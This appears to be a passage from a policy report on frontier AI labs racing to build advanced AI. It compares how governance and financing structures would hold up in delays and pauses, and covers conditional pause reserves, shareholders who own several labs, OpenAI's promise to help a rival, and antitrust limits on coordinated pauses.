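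One problem with the argument for racing is that every lab can make it. If two labs each believe they are the careful one, both will race, and at least one of them is wrong. The 10% and 30% in the example are also the lab's own estimates, which its staff have good reasons to want to believe. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei called for slower progress while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Removing the investors would remove one source of bias, but founders can want to win for other reasons.

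The argument also treats the rivals' risk as fixed. If a lab's pause took some pressure off its rivals and their risk fell from 30% to 25%, the overall risk would drop to just under 22%, even if the paused lab had made its own AI no safer. A small change in how rivals respond can therefore reverse the conclusion. In Gan's model, rivals do slow down when one lab makes a large cut, but under other assumptions a small cut can make them speed up.

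Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence, induces others to do the same, and that it could set a good example from second place. That last claim seems right for publishing safety research and welcoming outside evaluators, neither of which requires the best model. It is less convincing for studying new dangers, which may appear first in the strongest models.

The argument for racing is therefore strongest when the lab's lead is small, its rivals are demonstrably less careful and they wouldn't slow down. A controlling body should ask outside evaluators to compare the labs' safety before it accepts this argument. It should also ask the chief executive to write down in advance what result would change the decision.

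### Four scenarios

The table tests each structure on its own. Unless otherwise noted, the lab has long computing contracts like those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The tests assume that whoever can order a stop wants one.

In the first scenario, the lab delays its next model for three months. In the second, it pauses alone for twelve months, a rival releases a stronger model partway through, and sales halve. The third is the same as the second, except that the pause has no end date. In the fourth, all the leading labs pause for twelve months and can check on one another.

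| Structure | Three-month delay | Twelve months alone | Open-ended, alone | Coordinated pause | First thing to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control, as at OpenAI | Holds: directors can put safety first | Fails: the lab needs new money within months | Fails: no money, and staff leave | Doubtful: staff have fewer places to go, but the lab still needs money | Cash |
| Trust and founders' votes, as at Anthropic | Holds: investors can't replace the board | Holds: the share offering raised enough cash | Fails: the cash lasts about three years | Holds: the cash lasts longer because sales hold up | Agreement among the founders |
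| No product, as at SSI | Holds: it has no sales to lose | Doubtful: the cash may last, but the lab is worth less | Fails: it has no income | Holds: investors lose time but not their place | The next funding round |
| Living on profits | Holds: older models still sell | Doubtful: sales fall but the contracts continue | Fails, unless it can cancel the contracts | Holds: customers have no better model to buy | Sales |
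| Large endowment in other assets | Holds: it needs no outside money | Holds: for the same reason | Affordable, but the lab drops out of the race | Holds: unless AI shares drag down the whole market | Leaders' willingness to fall behind |
| Twelve-month pause reserve | Holds: it has money to spare | Holds: if its sales forecast was right | Fails: the money runs out after a year | Holds: better sales make the money last longer | The decision to declare a pause |
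| Pause clause lasting two years | Holds: nobody can demand early repayment | Holds: if the lab also has savings | Fails: the protections end | Doubtful: suppliers and investors are in trouble too | Investors' promise of new money |

Every structure gets through a three-month delay, which fits what happened in 2026. A lab would fail this test only if it were very short of money or if investors could replace its board within weeks.

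The twelve-month pause is harder mainly because the rival releases a new model. Until then, the paused lab can tell customers and staff that they are missing little. Afterwards, customers start to switch, and researchers who want to work on the best systems have a reason to leave. Cash can keep the lab open through this, but its old model will still be uncompetitive.

A lab that resumes in second place after a pause may also cut corners to catch up and lose much of the safety it gained. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in a two-player race developed less safely. Company directors may not behave like players in a game, but their incentive is similar. The conditions for restarting should therefore be in writing before the pause begins, while the lab is still ahead.

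Only a large endowment could pay for an open-ended unilateral pause, and no frontier lab has one. Even with one, the lab would gradually become a research institute working on older models. Some people would welcome that, but the lab's directors would have to accept that a rival will build the next model. Financing can keep the lab running, but it doesn't increase the lab's influence over the rival.

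A coordinated pause keeps labs from falling behind their rivals but creates new financial problems. A lab that pauses alone can rent its spare chips to others, and its suppliers can find new tenants. If every leading lab pauses, there may be few customers for all that capacity. Suppliers that agreed to let labs suspend their contracts at 40% of the normal price would then bear the loss themselves. Investors who had promised emergency money to several labs would also get requests from all of them at once. Anyone drafting such a promise should check how many others the investor has made.

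### Combining structures

The structures fail at different points, so some work much better together. If Anthropic's trustees could order a pause and a bank held an outside reserve of $60 billion to pay for it, the chief executive could no longer argue that the company couldn't afford to stop. The trustees could also make the retention payments needed to keep staff from siding with the founders against them. This combination should survive twelve months of pausing alone, but it wouldn't stop a chief executive from starting training before the trustees know about it.

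The $60 billion reserve would last twelve months if Anthropic had yearly sales of $100 billion when the pause began. A pause clause that let Anthropic suspend half its computing for a year at 40% of the price would save about $35 billion, which would make the reserve last about 17 months.

For a lab without a product, the best addition is a right to return chips. Under the spending assumed earlier for SSI, that right would make its money last more than 11 years instead of 17 months. A small lab could therefore afford an open-ended pause more easily than a large one, but its pause would also have less effect on the race.

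Some combinations add little. Giving a nonprofit more of the lab's own shares raises the nonprofit's wealth on paper but gives it no cash to use in a pause. A second body with the power to stop the lab also helps little if the same staff revolt would make both bodies give way.

All these combinations reduce uncovered bills or make the decision to stop more secure. But in the example, the lab that paused alone for twelve months would still be $85 billion worse off. To change that, an arrangement has to affect how rivals behave or how much the lab loses if one of them wins.

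### Stopping to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead, a commitment that dates from April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The details would depend on the case, but the Charter says a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

If OpenAI kept that promise, the race would have one fewer competitor. In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two labs take almost 28 months, with a 53% chance. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Gan doesn't give the remaining labs any extra chips or staff. A lab could use OpenAI's help to go faster, so the promise should require the lab to use that help for safety.

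The promise has never been tested, and it has gaps beyond OpenAI's freedom to judge who qualifies. Each of the leading labs could reasonably claim to be close to AGI, and no rival has agreed to accept the help or to share anything in return. According to Euronews, OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 omit the commitment. OpenAI had agreed with California and Delaware in 2025 to keep publishing the Charter, so the promise may remain published without guiding the company's decisions.

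Joining two leading labs would also put more power in one place, which is a reason not to want it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Brockman defend competition partly because it helps prevent such concentration.

In a more modest version, labs would agree to share the prize. Suppose two labs each promise the other a quarter of the $1,000 billion from winning. The winner keeps $750 billion, and the loser gets $450 billion instead of $200 billion. In the twelve-month example, the cost of falling behind drops from $137 billion to about $51 billion, while the gain from lower risk is $57 billion. Combined with full financing, this is just enough for the lab to choose to pause alone, but neither measure would be enough by itself.

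The gap between winning and losing also matters in a race between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calls this gap the winner's advantage, *W*. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Shareholders who own several labs

Some investors already share in the prize whoever wins. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has its own lab and a large stake in Anthropic, and its parent, Alphabet, has invested in SSI. Nvidia owns part of both SSI and Anthropic. When OpenAI goes public, many pension and index funds will probably own it alongside Anthropic and Google.

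An investor who owns stakes in rival labs loses less when one of them pauses unilaterally. Suppose a pause reduces a lab's value by $100 billion, of which $60 billion moves to a rival. Someone who owns 10% of only the paused lab loses $10 billion, while someone who owns 10% of both loses $4 billion, because their stake in the rival gains $6 billion. A shareholder with stakes across the economy has even more reason to worry about a catastrophe, which would damage everything they own.

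Economists disagree about whether such common ownership weakens competition. Many US airlines have the same large investors, and José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that this had raised ticket prices by 3% to 7% on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the evidence and found no such effect. They concluded that the earlier result came from the airlines' market shares, which were part of the measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines.

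Ticket prices are also an imperfect guide to a research race, because AI labs do two kinds of research that common owners should, in theory, treat differently. Owners should discourage research that mainly takes customers from another company they own, but encourage research that the other company can learn from.

If common ownership did make the race less intense, the effect could be large. When Gan makes arriving early half as decisive for who wins the prize, the three labs take about 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. An owner who didn't care which lab won might have a similar effect, but only if the labs' managers acted on that owner's wishes.

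Anthropic's outside investors currently have little reason to push for a slower race. The shares that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought in its November private sale carry no general vote, as Zinner reports, and the founders would outvote them even if they could vote. This structure protects Anthropic from pressure by impatient investors, but also by any who might want a slower race.

The largest common owners are poorly suited to asking for restraint, because most of them sell chips or computing and earn more if every lab keeps training. Google would also lose about $95 billion on its Anthropic stake if a pause halved the share price, although its Gemini models might gain some of Anthropic's customers. Pension funds would be better suited to it, since they have a stake in the whole economy and don't sell computing to the labs.

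### Reserves that depend on rivals

A lab could also set up a reserve that pays out only if its rivals stop too. The lab would then avoid spending billions on a pause that lets a rival overtake it, and its rivals would see that it could afford to stop if they did. No lab has announced such a reserve.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides the closest theory. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to top speed, while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, there is a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they can keep to a safe pace, and constant racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

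One of their examples shows why a firm's expectation about its rival matters. A firm with a small lead slows down so that safety can keep up. If its rival also slows down once it catches up, both are better off than if they had raced. If the rival always races, the leader gets a safe interval but loses its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing straight away. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

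A conditional reserve is meant to change this expectation. The lab would pause while its rivals paused and resume if one of them didn't, and everyone would know it had the money to follow through. In some of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, the threat of resuming is enough to keep both firms slow.

One lab has to stop first, but if every lab's reserve pays out only after the others have stopped, none will pay out. A better design would pay for the first three months of a pause unconditionally and for the next nine only if rivals had joined. In the earlier example, a fully financed lab would accept pausing alone for three months but not twelve, so three months is about as long as it could reasonably pause without rivals.

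Each lab must also be able to see whether its rivals are holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find that cooperation becomes harder when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model. Suppose labs agree to develop only as fast as safety improves, which is half their top speed. A lab that secretly works at full speed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Outside evaluators with access to each lab's computing records could detect cheating sooner. Payments from the reserve should be monthly for the same reason.

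More openness isn't always safer, though. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, letting two teams with an enmity of 1 see each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when *µ* is 1, because a team with a narrow lead takes more risks to keep it. The teams in the model choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other later. Labs that can respond should benefit more from openness. An evaluator could reduce the danger by reporting only whether a lab had stopped, not how good its models were.

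The contract must also name the rivals it covers. If it requires every lab in the world to stop, it will probably never pay out, but if it covers only two American labs, a third could overtake them all. One solution is to list the labs within about a year of the frontier and let an independent body update the list.

Even a well-designed conditional reserve can let a lab avoid responsibility. The lab could announce $60 billion for a coordinated pause, knowing that its rivals would never agree, and get credit for money it didn't expect to spend. The unconditional first payment makes this harder. The reserve also shouldn't replace the lab's duty to stop if its own model is out of control, whatever its rivals are doing.

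### What competition law allows

Most ways of changing the race involve cooperation between competitors, so they carry much the same antitrust risk as a joint pause. Sharing training schedules or computing budgets could also create antitrust risk, because these are commercially sensitive. A safety motive would help explain an agreement between labs, but wouldn't automatically make the agreement legal.

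A reserve that one lab designs alone carries less antitrust risk than one that several labs design together. A company may decide for itself to slow down, taking its rivals' behaviour into account. But a public offer to stop if others do could look like an invitation to collude, so the lab should get legal advice before announcing its conditions. Sharing information would carry less risk if an evaluator collected the confidential records and told the labs only whether each had complied.

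If a lab stopped to help a rival and handed over its staff, chips and models, that could amount to a merger. Sharing the prize might also attract antitrust scrutiny. US law is more lenient towards investors who buy shares purely as an investment, and a fund that owned shares in several labs could lose that leniency if it pressed them to slow down. The law also generally bars anyone from being a director of two competing companies.

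The government has been more relaxed about meetings on safety standards. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other AI and chip companies promised internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings to set standards. Gan notes that the meetings may still raise antitrust concerns, although under US guidance some joint research and standard-setting is judged by weighing its benefits against its harms. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race.

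An agreement on speed would need firmer legal support. In March 2026 a White House economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, said that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But he also called it "a blessing" that labs kept overtaking one another, and a coordinated pause would stop that. Labs that want to prepare for such a pause should ask for a law that permits it, or at least written guidance from the antitrust agencies, before they put money into a reserve that depends on it.
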